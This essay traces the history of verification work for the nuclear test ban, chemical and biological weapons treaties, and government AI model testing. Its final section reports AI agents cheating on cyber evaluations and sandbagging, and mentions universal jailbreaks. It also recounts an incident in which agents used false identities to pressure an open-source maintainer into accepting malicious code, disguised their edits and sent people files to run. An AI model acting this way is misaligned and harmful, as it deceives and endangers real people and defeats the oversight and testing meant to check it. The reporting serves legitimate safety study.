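The experts left the terms of a treaty to negotiators. They described their system as a way of helping states with "their national verification", so they did not have to settle who would declare a violation. This made it easy for governments to take part. A delegation could help design a network without promising to accept a ban, and a government that did not want a ban could point out that the technical work was unfinished.

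Both of the group's chairmen, Ulf Ericsson and then Ola Dahlman, came from Sweden. Ringdal came from Norway, although Norway was only an observer at the conference itself. Neither country had weapons to test, but both had an interest in the outcome. Fallout from the Soviet test site on Novaya Zemlya had reached Norway, and the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal had been promoting Nordic work on detection since 1966.

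In its first report, in March 1978, the group proposed a network of more than 50 stations. Each would routinely send a short description of every signal it detected, including arrival time and amplitude, over the communications system that weather services already used. The experts called these descriptions Level I data and the full recordings Level II data. Stations would send the full recordings only when a government asked about a particular event. International centres would combine the readings into lists of events. Most of the good stations were in the northern hemisphere, and six years later the group reported that this had hardly changed.

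### NORSAR

Norway's bedrock is good for recording Soviet explosions, and in 1967 the United States proposed building a very large seismic array there. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1968. By July 1970 the Norwegian defence research establishment had installed 22 clusters of seismometers in an area 110 km across, and Norway's research council had set up an institute, NORSAR, to run them. In the first two years the United States contributed 8.3 million kroner, about 97% of the money, and the council contributed 0.22 million.

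The agreement allowed open sharing of the data. The builders put the data centre outside the defence establishment's fence to show the project was not secret. Ivan Passechnik, who later became the main Soviet spokesman in the group, spoke at NORSAR's 1971 seminar, and scientists from Moscow visited in the following years.

Despite its openness, the institute was still vulnerable to changes in its sponsor's plans. In December 1970 ARPA raised the possibility of closing the array by mid-1972. In 1976 Carl Romney, by then at ARPA, proposed keeping only three of the 22 clusters for recording P-waves. The Norwegians persuaded the Americans to keep seven. The Americans needed only three for monitoring, so NORSAR could use the other four for experiments.

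Its scientists used one of these sites to try a much smaller array, with six seismometers in an area about two kilometres across. A wave reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time, so the scientists could calculate the direction it came from. They could calculate the distance from the delay between the P-wave and the slower Lg wave. The resulting locations differed from those of the whole Nordic network by a median of 30 km, and the network's own locations were uncertain by 10 to 30 km or more. The finished array, NORESS, opened in 1985 with 25 seismometers. In December 1988, it and the large array automatically detected a Soviet test of only 0.2 kt in Kazakhstan. Ringdal and his co-authors know of no other station outside the Soviet Union that detected the test.

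NORSAR also found evidence that one way of cheating would not work: setting off a bomb just after a large earthquake to hide it in the shaking. In a recording from September 1979, the waves of a Soviet explosion below 1 kt arrived a minute after those of a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Kamchatka. The earthquake dominated the record at the frequencies analysts normally used, but the explosion stood out clearly at slightly higher ones.

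The dispute over yields provides the best evidence that NORSAR reached its own conclusions. In 1987, while the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the 150 kt limit, Ringdal and a colleague reported that explosions in the southern part of the Semipalatinsk site produced P-waves that were unusually strong relative to their Lg waves. The tests that had appeared to exceed the limit were in that part of the site. NORSAR published this finding while the United States was still paying for most of its research.

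American support shrank after 1993, when Congress told ARPA to stop concentrating on experimental arrays. The Norwegian foreign ministry replaced much of the money, raising its contract from about 2.1 million kroner in 1995 to 8.2 million in 1998. The US Air Force was to keep paying for the large array.

### Three trials

The group eventually held three full rehearsals of the network. It had been asking for one since 1978, because it did not think anyone could accurately calculate how well the network would perform.

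| Dates | Countries and stations | Data centres | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | Equipment and procedures varied too much; stations exchanged only basic readings | A new design in 1989 that made more use of full recordings |
| April to June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | The same three and Canberra | Four centres analysed the same events and took turns to merge the results; the software was not good enough for a larger trial | One centre and new software |
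| January 1995 to March 2000 | 60 countries, 133 stations by the end | Arlington | The network still had fewer stations than the treaty required | The treaty organisation took over the software and continued building |

The 1989 redesign depended on a change in the Soviet position. Soviet delegates had wanted to move slowly, and for many years their experts did not attend workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, a year after Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador suggested that the international centres should also process full recordings, which would let seismologists check whether a station had read a signal correctly. They could not do this from arrival times alone. The following May a Soviet delegation visited NORESS, including Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, who reportedly called it "amazing".

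The software had to match readings from different stations to events. The traditional method started with a trial location and searched for readings that fitted it. In 1989, NORSAR developed another method, which covers the Earth with a grid of points (2,562 in the global version). For each point, the computer calculates when waves from an event there would reach each station and adds up the readings that match. If enough readings match, it declares an event.

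Participation was voluntary, and each country paid for its own part. The United States paid the most because it funded the Arlington centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. The group therefore depended on one government for much of its funding, although it was independent in other respects.

### From trial to treaty

The conference opened negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994 and decided to take account of the group's work. Peter Marshall, a British scientist, chaired the experts who designed the monitoring system. Many of these experts also belonged to the group. They took most of the treaty's 50 primary seismic stations from the trial that was about to begin. The group proposed 128 auxiliary stations, which would supply recordings on request to help locate seismic events more accurately, and the negotiators settled on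 120.

The negotiators also included three technologies that had never had a comparable international trial. The treaty provides for 60 stations to pick up low-frequency sound in the air, 11 to detect sound in the oceans, and 80 to sample the air for radioactive material. The negotiators considered a satellite system but found it too expensive.

Governments bargained over some of the stations. China wanted another ocean station north of Norway, and Russia refused. Norway then offered a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could also record sound waves from the sea, and both countries accepted. In January 1996 Russia objected that the network would monitor its test site at Novaya Zemlya more closely than the American site in Nevada. The nuclear powers agreed to add a primary array about 250 km from the Nevada site and to upgrade a station in Kazakhstan near the Chinese border. They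 downgraded two others to keep the number of primary stations at 50.

### Did the group make the treaty possible?

*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a complete ban alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. This is plausible, since the meetings gave governments a reason to keep employing specialists. But although the group had an outline of the network in 1978, the conference did not agree to negotiate until August 1993, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. Even the group's own work had advanced faster after Soviet policy changed.

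Negotiators agreed on 151 stations for the other monitoring technologies in about two years, although few countries had any experience with them. Judging by this rough comparison, they could probably have agreed on a seismic network without twenty years of preparation, but it would have been harder to defend after so many disputes over underground tests. The group gave negotiators a network that was already running and specialists who had worked together for years.

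Seismology could not help with the final obstacle, which was that India and Iran opposed the text and the conference could act only by consensus. India wanted a commitment to nuclear disarmament by a fixed date. It also objected to the rule that the treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries, including India, ratify it. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes how supporters took the unusual step of bringing the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. The vote was 158 to 3.

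The end of the Cold War therefore explains the treaty's timing much better than the group's work does. The group's influence is clearer in what the treaty contains, above all its seismic network and single data centre.

### From the station to the government

The primary stations send their recordings continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Computers there detect signals and combine them into events, and the centre requests recordings from auxiliary stations to locate the events more accurately. After analysts review the results, the centre issues a bulletin of events and a shorter list that leaves out events that meet agreed criteria for natural ones. Member states can also get the raw recordings.

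The negotiators left it to the member states, rather than the centre, to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. States can add data from their own satellites and instruments. At the IAEA, by contrast, the agency's own staff assess whether states are complying. The test ban arrangement protects governments from an accusation by an international office, but it favours countries that can afford specialists. Norway made NORSAR its national data centre in 1999, so its government gets assessments that the Vienna staff have no mandate to provide.

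If an event looks suspicious, a member state can ask for an on-site inspection, but only after the treaty comes into force. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve the inspection. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres and could eventually drill for radioactive debris.

The CTBTO (2026), the organisation building the network, reported that 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it as of February 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. The network operates anyway, with 307 of its planned 337 stations and laboratories certified, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Its budget depends on the states that have signed. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems were threatening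 the monitoring.

### 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its tests. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated the treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified. China denied it and said the United States wanted a pretext for testing again. Trump had announced in October 2025 that American tests would resume.

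The same day, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that the country's ambassador in Vienna had cited the statement to defend China. But the statement could not rule out a smaller explosion, or a larger one in a cavity.

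On 17 February American officials gave a time, 09:18 GMT, and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then gave a more cautious answer than the first, saying its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at about that time. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and their cause could not be determined from those data alone.

The formula for Semipalatinsk gives a rough idea of what a magnitude of 2.75 could mean:

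log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27, so Y ≈ 0.005 kt

That is about five tonnes for a bomb packed tightly in rock. According to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites, a cavity in rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield could have been 100 to 200 tonnes. The calculation could be several times too high or too low, because it uses a formula for much larger explosions at a different site. It shows only that a hidden test could have produced a signal of this size, and a small earthquake could have too.

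The location does not settle the matter either. The two positions the CTBTO gave are about 60 km apart, and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) puts them more than 100 km from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Locations estimated from weak signals can be far off. In September 1979 Soviet engineers set off an explosion of a third of a kiloton in a Ukrainian coal mine. NORSAR's computer detected it but placed it almost 500 km from the mine, and an analyst left it out of NORSAR's bulletin. NORSAR learned what the signal was only in 1992, after a Russian newspaper revealed the explosion. The network is much better now, but the 2020 events were also much smaller than the 1979 explosion.

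Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that a remote station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event. NORSAR examined the signal independently and on 19 February published its assessment, which Liang quotes. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they often are in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce similar signals, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and said it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. The event was probably too small for the more reliable comparison of body waves with surface waves.

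Other evidence has not resolved the question. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test* found no sign of a test in images of the site, though a test in a cavity might leave few visible signs. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* agrees that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but argues that Germany should take the possibility of a violation seriously. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, compared the day's recordings with those of other events. This technique can find signals too weak for normal processing, and at a known test site it might reveal explosions of only a few tonnes. A close match with an old test would be strong evidence of an event's location but weaker evidence of its cause.

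Inspectors could have looked for radioactive traces, but even that would have been difficult. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 18 km, so it could not have included both positions the CTBTO published. China, the United States and seven other countries must also still ratify the treaty before anyone can request an inspection.

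## Chemical and biological weapons, where industry held the knowledge

An inspector looking for chemical or biological weapons has to visit private companies, because much of the equipment that can make such weapons can also make pesticides, medicines and vaccines. The companies know their plants better than any official, and they have trade secrets to protect.

Governments have twice tried to open such plants to international inspectors. They succeeded with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993. They also spent about ten years trying to add inspections to the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, but that effort collapsed in July 2001.

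### The Finnish Blue Books

An inspector who takes a sample from a plant needs a laboratory to identify what is in it, and the inspected country has to trust the result. Chemists at the University of Helsinki began working on this in 1973. In 1994 their project became an institute, VERIFIN, funded mostly by the Finnish foreign ministry. The university says the project was the first to do such research outside the military and publish it openly.

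Between 1977 and 1994, the Finns presented 22 reports, known as Blue Books, to the treaty negotiators in Geneva, according to the history on VERIFIN's *Blue Book* page. The reports covered methods of analysis, reference data and training. A chemist identifies a compound by comparing its instrument reading with that of a known sample, and the comparison is reliable only if both readings come from the same procedure. The Finns therefore wanted every laboratory to use the same procedures. They also needed samples of the chemicals the treaty would control, and Britain donated some.

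In September 1988, Marjatta Rautio, who worked on the project, described a way to check the laboratories themselves, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Eighty-First Plenary Meeting* (1988). Each sample would carry only a code, so the analysts would not know which plant it came from or who had collected it. Some samples would be controls with known contents, and a computer would flag any laboratory that got them wrong. The codes would protect the company's secrets and make it harder for a laboratory to favour one side.

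The Finns then organised round-robin tests, in which several laboratories analyse the same samples and the organisers compare the results. The samples in the Conference on Disarmament's *International Interlaboratory Comparison (Round-Robin) Test for the Verification of Chemical Disarmament* (1992) imitated those from a military facility, and a later test used water and soil. In 1994 the staff setting up the new treaty organisation coordinated their own comparison.

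That organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, still tests laboratories with prepared samples whose contents they do not know. If a laboratory performs well, the OPCW designates it to analyse real samples from inspections. VERIFIN is one of these designated laboratories and has also helped to evaluate the test results, according to the Finnish foreign minister's speech *Finland and Arms Control* (Tuomioja, 2013). In 2013, it was one of four designated laboratories that analysed the United Nations' samples from Syria.

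VERIFIN still depends on the foreign ministry, and many of the other laboratories that contributed to the 2023 Blue Book belong to defence ministries, including some in China, India and Britain. Confidence in their results therefore comes more from the blind tests and from having several laboratories analyse the same case than from who employs the chemists.

### Rehearsals in factories

The negotiators planned two main kinds of inspection. Routine inspections would check plants that a country had declared. Challenge inspections would let one country send inspectors to a suspicious site in another, declared or not. Cooper (1990), a British adviser at the talks, recalled in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators first saw challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort.

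Before the treaty was finished, governments rehearsed both kinds of inspection at their own factories and bases. East Germany tried a challenge inspection at a chemical plant, and its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) proposed that inspectors work in stages, moving to a more intrusive stage only if the results so far called for it. The United States tested this approach in two trials. Britain ran four trials at military sites and concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning secrets, even where nuclear weapons were stored. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, concluded from the reports that disputes over confidentiality were much easier to settle when inspectors and plant staff cooperated.

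These trials helped to develop "managed access", which lets inspectors check whether a plant is making a banned chemical without learning how the company makes its legal products so cheaply. The company can cover unrelated equipment, for example, or the host country can suggest another way to answer the inspectors' question. In the British version, inspectors saw only part of a sensitive site but chose that part at random. The draft treaty let the host protect its secrets as long as it demonstrated compliance. The weapons laboratories later built information barriers for warheads, which used electronics for the same purpose.

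The 1991 draft did not settle the hard question of who would decide if the inspectors wanted to see more than the host would show. Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States proposed that the host should have to approve the boundary of the site, and other delegations criticised this. According to Greco, some American officials also wanted a limited right to refuse challenge inspections to protect military secrets. In the 1962 test ban talks, the United States had insisted on compulsory inspections.

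Managed access does not remove the risk to trade secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) pointed out that an international team could include inspectors from competing countries, and that the danger depended partly on how often inspectors visited and whether someone would pay for what they learned. But the Office thought inspections might add only slightly to industrial espionage, since spies had many other methods. It advised companies to work out which equipment to cover and hold mock inspections before a real inspection.

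Too much secrecy also has drawbacks. Greco noted that the IAEA had protected companies' information well, but that governments were now more worried about whether it could warn them early enough about the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Why chemical companies helped

American chemical companies had once lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons. By the 1990s they supported a much stricter treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), possibly in part to repair reputations damaged by Agent Orange, the herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reported that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had backed the convention for more than a decade. The association's 193 members accounted for over 90% of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals.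 The treaty might also benefit companies commercially by eventually loosening some export controls.

Industry representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, and in June 1991 the main industry associations jointly proposed ways to verify that plants were not making weapons. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a similar role for industry in an AI inspectorate.

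The companies were also defending their own interests. The European industry association wanted an additional type of inspection to cover only the most dangerous chemicals, while most Western governments wanted it to cover more. Companies favored a separate agreement for each plant, setting out what inspectors could see, but Sweden objected that this would be too expensive. The final treaty allowed such agreements, gave plants advance notice and limited how long inspectors could stay.

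The treaty divides the chemicals into three lists, or schedules, and sets different thresholds for each. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals does not have to declare that production. For chemicals on the second list, the threshold ranges from 1 kg to 1 tonne. These limits kept the number of inspections manageable. By 1998 countries had declared 119 plants that handled chemicals on the second list and were open to inspection.

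### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful purpose. The same culture of anthrax bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

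In 1979 anthrax broke out near a secret Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but the exchange was voluntary, and SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, found that only 12 countries had taken part in all of the first seven rounds. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that Sverdlovsk had housed a weapons programme.

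In 1991, some members wanted to negotiate inspections. The United States refused because it thought no international body could verify the ban, but it agreed to a technical study. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes the study as a compromise that let supporters of inspections wait for American policy to change. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. Its *Report* (1993) covers 21 possible measures. Some, such as reading scientific publications, taking satellite photographs or requiring countries to declare their facilities, could be done from a distance. Others, such as interviewing staff, taking samples or giving medical examinations, required a visit. The experts assessed how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish legal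 from illegal work and resolve doubts, and what it would mean for costs, the law, research and trade secrets. They also examined five combinations of measures.

The experts concluded that no single measure could show whether a country had a weapons programme, but that some measures would strengthen the convention and some would work better in combination. Many of the measures also required agreed lists of dangerous agents, which the experts found hard to draw up.

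Three governments described trial inspections to the group. The Netherlands and Canada had visited a large vaccine plant, and Britain had visited a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three said the visits had not compromised commercial secrets. The visits were evidence that managed access could work in biology, but they did not show that inspectors would find a hidden weapons programme.

Ward calls the results of VEREX "vague and inconclusive". The criticism is partly fair, because the experts' summary doesn't estimate how likely any combination of measures was to catch a violator, whereas the test ban experts of 1958 had given diplomats a figure to argue about. But the VEREX experts had a harder problem and had to agree on every word.

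### Six years of talks

American policy changed under Clinton. His administration also doubted that anyone could fully verify the ban, but thought more openness would help deter violations. In 1994 the convention's members agreed to negotiate an additional treaty, called a protocol, and talks began the next year.

Several governments had other aims for the protocol. Russia asked for definitions and threshold amounts of each agent, below which a facility would count as innocent. Thresholds suit chemicals better than bacteria, because a small starter culture can grow into a large quantity within days. Ward suspects that Russia wanted to protect a continuing weapons programme. Its delegates were still repeating the story about tainted meat. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted limits on Western export controls, and many developing countries wanted technical aid.

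On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also chaired VEREX, proposed a compromise text. Countries would have to declare the facilities that mattered most. Inspectors would visit some of these at random, clear up doubts about declarations, and investigate suspected violations. Surveys suggested that the declarations would be manageable. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them.

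### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft biological weapons protocol, even with changes. He gave the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Pearson, Dando and Sims, three British academics who supported the protocol, answered them one by one in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001).

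| American objection | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|
| Thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant. No list of them would stay accurate. | The protocol covered only the most relevant facilities, which numbered in the tens in most European countries. |
| Most random visits would go to countries unlikely to cheat. Even the most intrusive inspections would not give complete information. | No inspection system gives complete information. The existing convention had no visits at all. |
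| Only a limited number of recognisable plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, but almost any sizeable biological facility could work on weapons. | Iraq made chemical agents only when it needed them, so its plants did not fit this picture. The chemical treaty also leaves out many small producers. |
| Visits could expose defence research and trade secrets. A plant's capacity, for instance, reveals the size of its market. | Declarations would not require confidential business information, and the text already included safeguards and changes the Americans had requested. |

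Mahley judged the protocol by whether it would catch or deter a determined violator, while the academics judged it by whether it would be better than having no inspections. By their own standard, the academics had a strong case. They could also show that the United States had accepted the basic approach in 1994 and, as late as 1998, had joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits and investigations.

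They were less convincing about deterrence. A country could put its weapons work in an undeclared facility, where random visits would never go. Inspectors could reach it only through an investigation, which the academics rated as the strongest deterrent but expected to be extremely rare.

The drug industry shared some of the American objections. Its main American association feared that companies would lose confidential information, suffer damage to their reputations from false suspicions, and face expensive new rules. A German official told the Washington Post that business lobbying, including by American companies, had already weakened the inspection provisions. The remark comes second-hand from the World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan source, but it fits the industry's stated position.

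### Why one treaty got inspections

Technical preparation explains only part of the difference. The chemical negotiators had Finland's methods, tested laboratories and many trial inspections. The biological negotiators had less, but they did have VEREX, a few trials and national surveys of facilities. More trials might have shown how often inspectors would miss a hidden programme, but probably would not have satisfied Mahley, whose main point was that inspectors would be looking in the wrong places.

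The agents themselves mattered more. According to Ward, a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and the equipment to make it could fit in a single room. A country would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate plant when it wanted the weapon. Chemical weapons require much larger amounts, so it makes sense to watch the larger producers. The chemical treaty has gaps too, as the protocol's supporters rightly said, but someone making biological weapons could hide in much smaller ones.

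Industry had similar concerns about secrecy in both cases. American drug and biotechnology associations supported the chemical treaty, so they did not oppose all inspections. But biological inspections would have affected their own plants much more, and, unlike the chemical companies, they did not need to repair a reputation for making weapons. Their lobbying probably weakened the protocol, but it alone does not explain why the Bush administration rejected even an amended version. Mahley also cited defence research, export controls and the difficulty of catching violators.

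Politics determined when the talks ended. The chemical negotiators finished just after the Cold War, when Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran was a recent memory. The biological talks collapsed after a new American administration rejected the draft protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the administration's review had found 37 problems with the text. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said Clinton's officials would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that they would have "embraced" the protocol.

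It is less clear that the protocol would have survived with American support. In July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries at the talks said the chairman's text should be the basis for a final decision, without necessarily accepting its terms. In May, China, Iran and Pakistan were among the countries that asked to return to the previous draft, and Russia wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Ward concludes that the talks would have failed anyway. He had reason to spread the blame, but the objections he cites were on record before the American rejection. They might still have been negotiable, since chairmen's compromises had overcome similar complaints in the chemical and test ban talks.

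Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States, and they could not agree on a final report because they were divided over whether it should blame Washington. The convention still has no inspectors. Compliance and verification were on the BWC Working Group's agenda again in October 2025, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

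## Government bodies that test AI models

The chemical weapons negotiators could ask companies how a plant worked, and inspectors could later visit it. Governments that want to know what an AI system can do also have to start with companies, which train the most capable models on their own computers and decide who else may examine them. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have set up public bodies to run their own tests on models, and the European Union has given a public body the power to demand access to them.

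Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. A model becomes an agent when software lets it run commands, read the results and try again, so it can work through many steps without help. The testers mainly want to know whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, whether its safeguards would prevent this, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do.

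### The British institute

In June 2023 only one AI researcher worked for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) (AI Security Institute, 2024). That November the government launched an AI Safety Institute at an international summit. The institute had about two dozen researchers within a few months. It now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it pays less than private companies.

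In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle, then the science secretary, explained the change in a letter to Parliament. He wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

AISI is a directorate of DSIT and gets access to models through agreements with companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. They still judge it highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found in models before their release.

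The institute's funding is easier to trace than its counterparts'. DSIT has set aside £240 million for it in the research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and gave another £100 million to a new laboratory for biological risks. Ministers also cite £500 million, but that includes cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI describes its computing resources only as "substantial".

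### From task to score

AISI focuses on models that it expects to match or surpass the best existing ones, and it often gets access to them before the public does. In the cheapest kind of test, a model answers hundreds of questions and software scores the answers. This measures the model's knowledge, but not its ability to carry out a long piece of work.

The institute tests this for cyberattacks by building simulated networks called cyber ranges, where an agent has to reach a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff run the agent inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which is meant to keep it away from AISI's other systems. They also choose which tools it may use and how much computing power it may use. Companies normally add filters that block dangerous requests. AISI can have these switched off to find out the most a model could do for an attacker who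 got around them.

The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the staff run the task many times. If it solves the task in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, the standard error is about 0.15, and the true success rate could plausibly be from 30% to 90%. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, but the test costs ten times as much. In 2026 AISI released a program that keeps running the tasks whose estimates are still uncertain and stops the others.

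A model's score also depends on how much computing power the test allows, much as a seismic network's detection limit depends on the number of seismometers. An agent that fails after an hour might succeed with ten. In July AISI warned that cheap tests could make a model look less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government with little computing power would therefore tend to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

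Finally, staff have to read the record of what the agent did, because its score can mislead. An agent can score high by finding a shortcut, and in July the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models can also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tried ten ways of detecting this in an exercise where one team hid the behaviour and another looked for it. The records of long runs are too big to read in full, so software searches them first and staff check the passages it picks out.

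AISI tests safeguards separately by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of such work. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving but every system tested was still vulnerable. Two months later AISI described an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

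### Two results on cyberattacks

One of AISI's main measurements is the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish on their own, usually expressed as the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the institute found that capability was doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The new rate amounts to an eightfold increase over a year, compared with a little less than threefold at the old one. AISI calls the set of tasks "narrow", so the trend may not hold for other kinds of attack. But results from longer simulations were consistent with the trend. By early May, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

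The second result concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a company has released one, it cannot withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. The AI Security Institute compared the newest open models with older closed ones on the same kinds of cyber tests. In July it reported that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

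Open models can lag by fewer months without being closer in ability, because all models are now improving faster. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every D months, a model L months behind can finish tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as the leader can. Combining the two results gives a rough comparison.

| | Lag | Doubling time | Length of task an open model can finish, compared with the leading closed model |
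|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | about 8 months | 42% to 59% |
| Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | about 4 months | 30% to 50% |

On these figures, open models were fewer months behind than before but slightly further behind in ability. The calculation assumes that each doubling time held throughout its period, which can only be approximately true. The lag in months matters more to a government that has to repair its computer systems before attackers can download the tools to break into them.

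### Agents on the open internet

In late July 2026 AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. Staff switched off the companies' cyber filters and left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools.

On the morning of 28 July, the AI Security Institute's security monitors noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent was trying to put malicious code into a real open-source project, a program whose code is public and maintained by volunteers and companies. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the agent researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities to press one of them to accept its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the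 code.

The agent also sent real people files for them or their AI coding tools to run. It left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. They eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
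|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents used what an earlier one had left them. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the intended limits, though some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

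AISI emphasised that staff had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent had broken out of the virtual machines. It is still unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute's technical report lists five possible causes, including that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

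AISI could have avoided some of this. It already restricted network access in all its other evaluations, and in April it had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of its research. The institute conceded that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

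AISI promised to limit what agents on the cyber ranges could reach and to make staff justify any internet access. It would also add live monitoring that could block an agent that exceeded its limits. Staff would check that tasks could be solved in the intended way and search past evaluations for similar behaviour. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October, described the changes AISI had made and the work that remained. AISI also planned to have METR, an independent group that tests AI models, review the incident.

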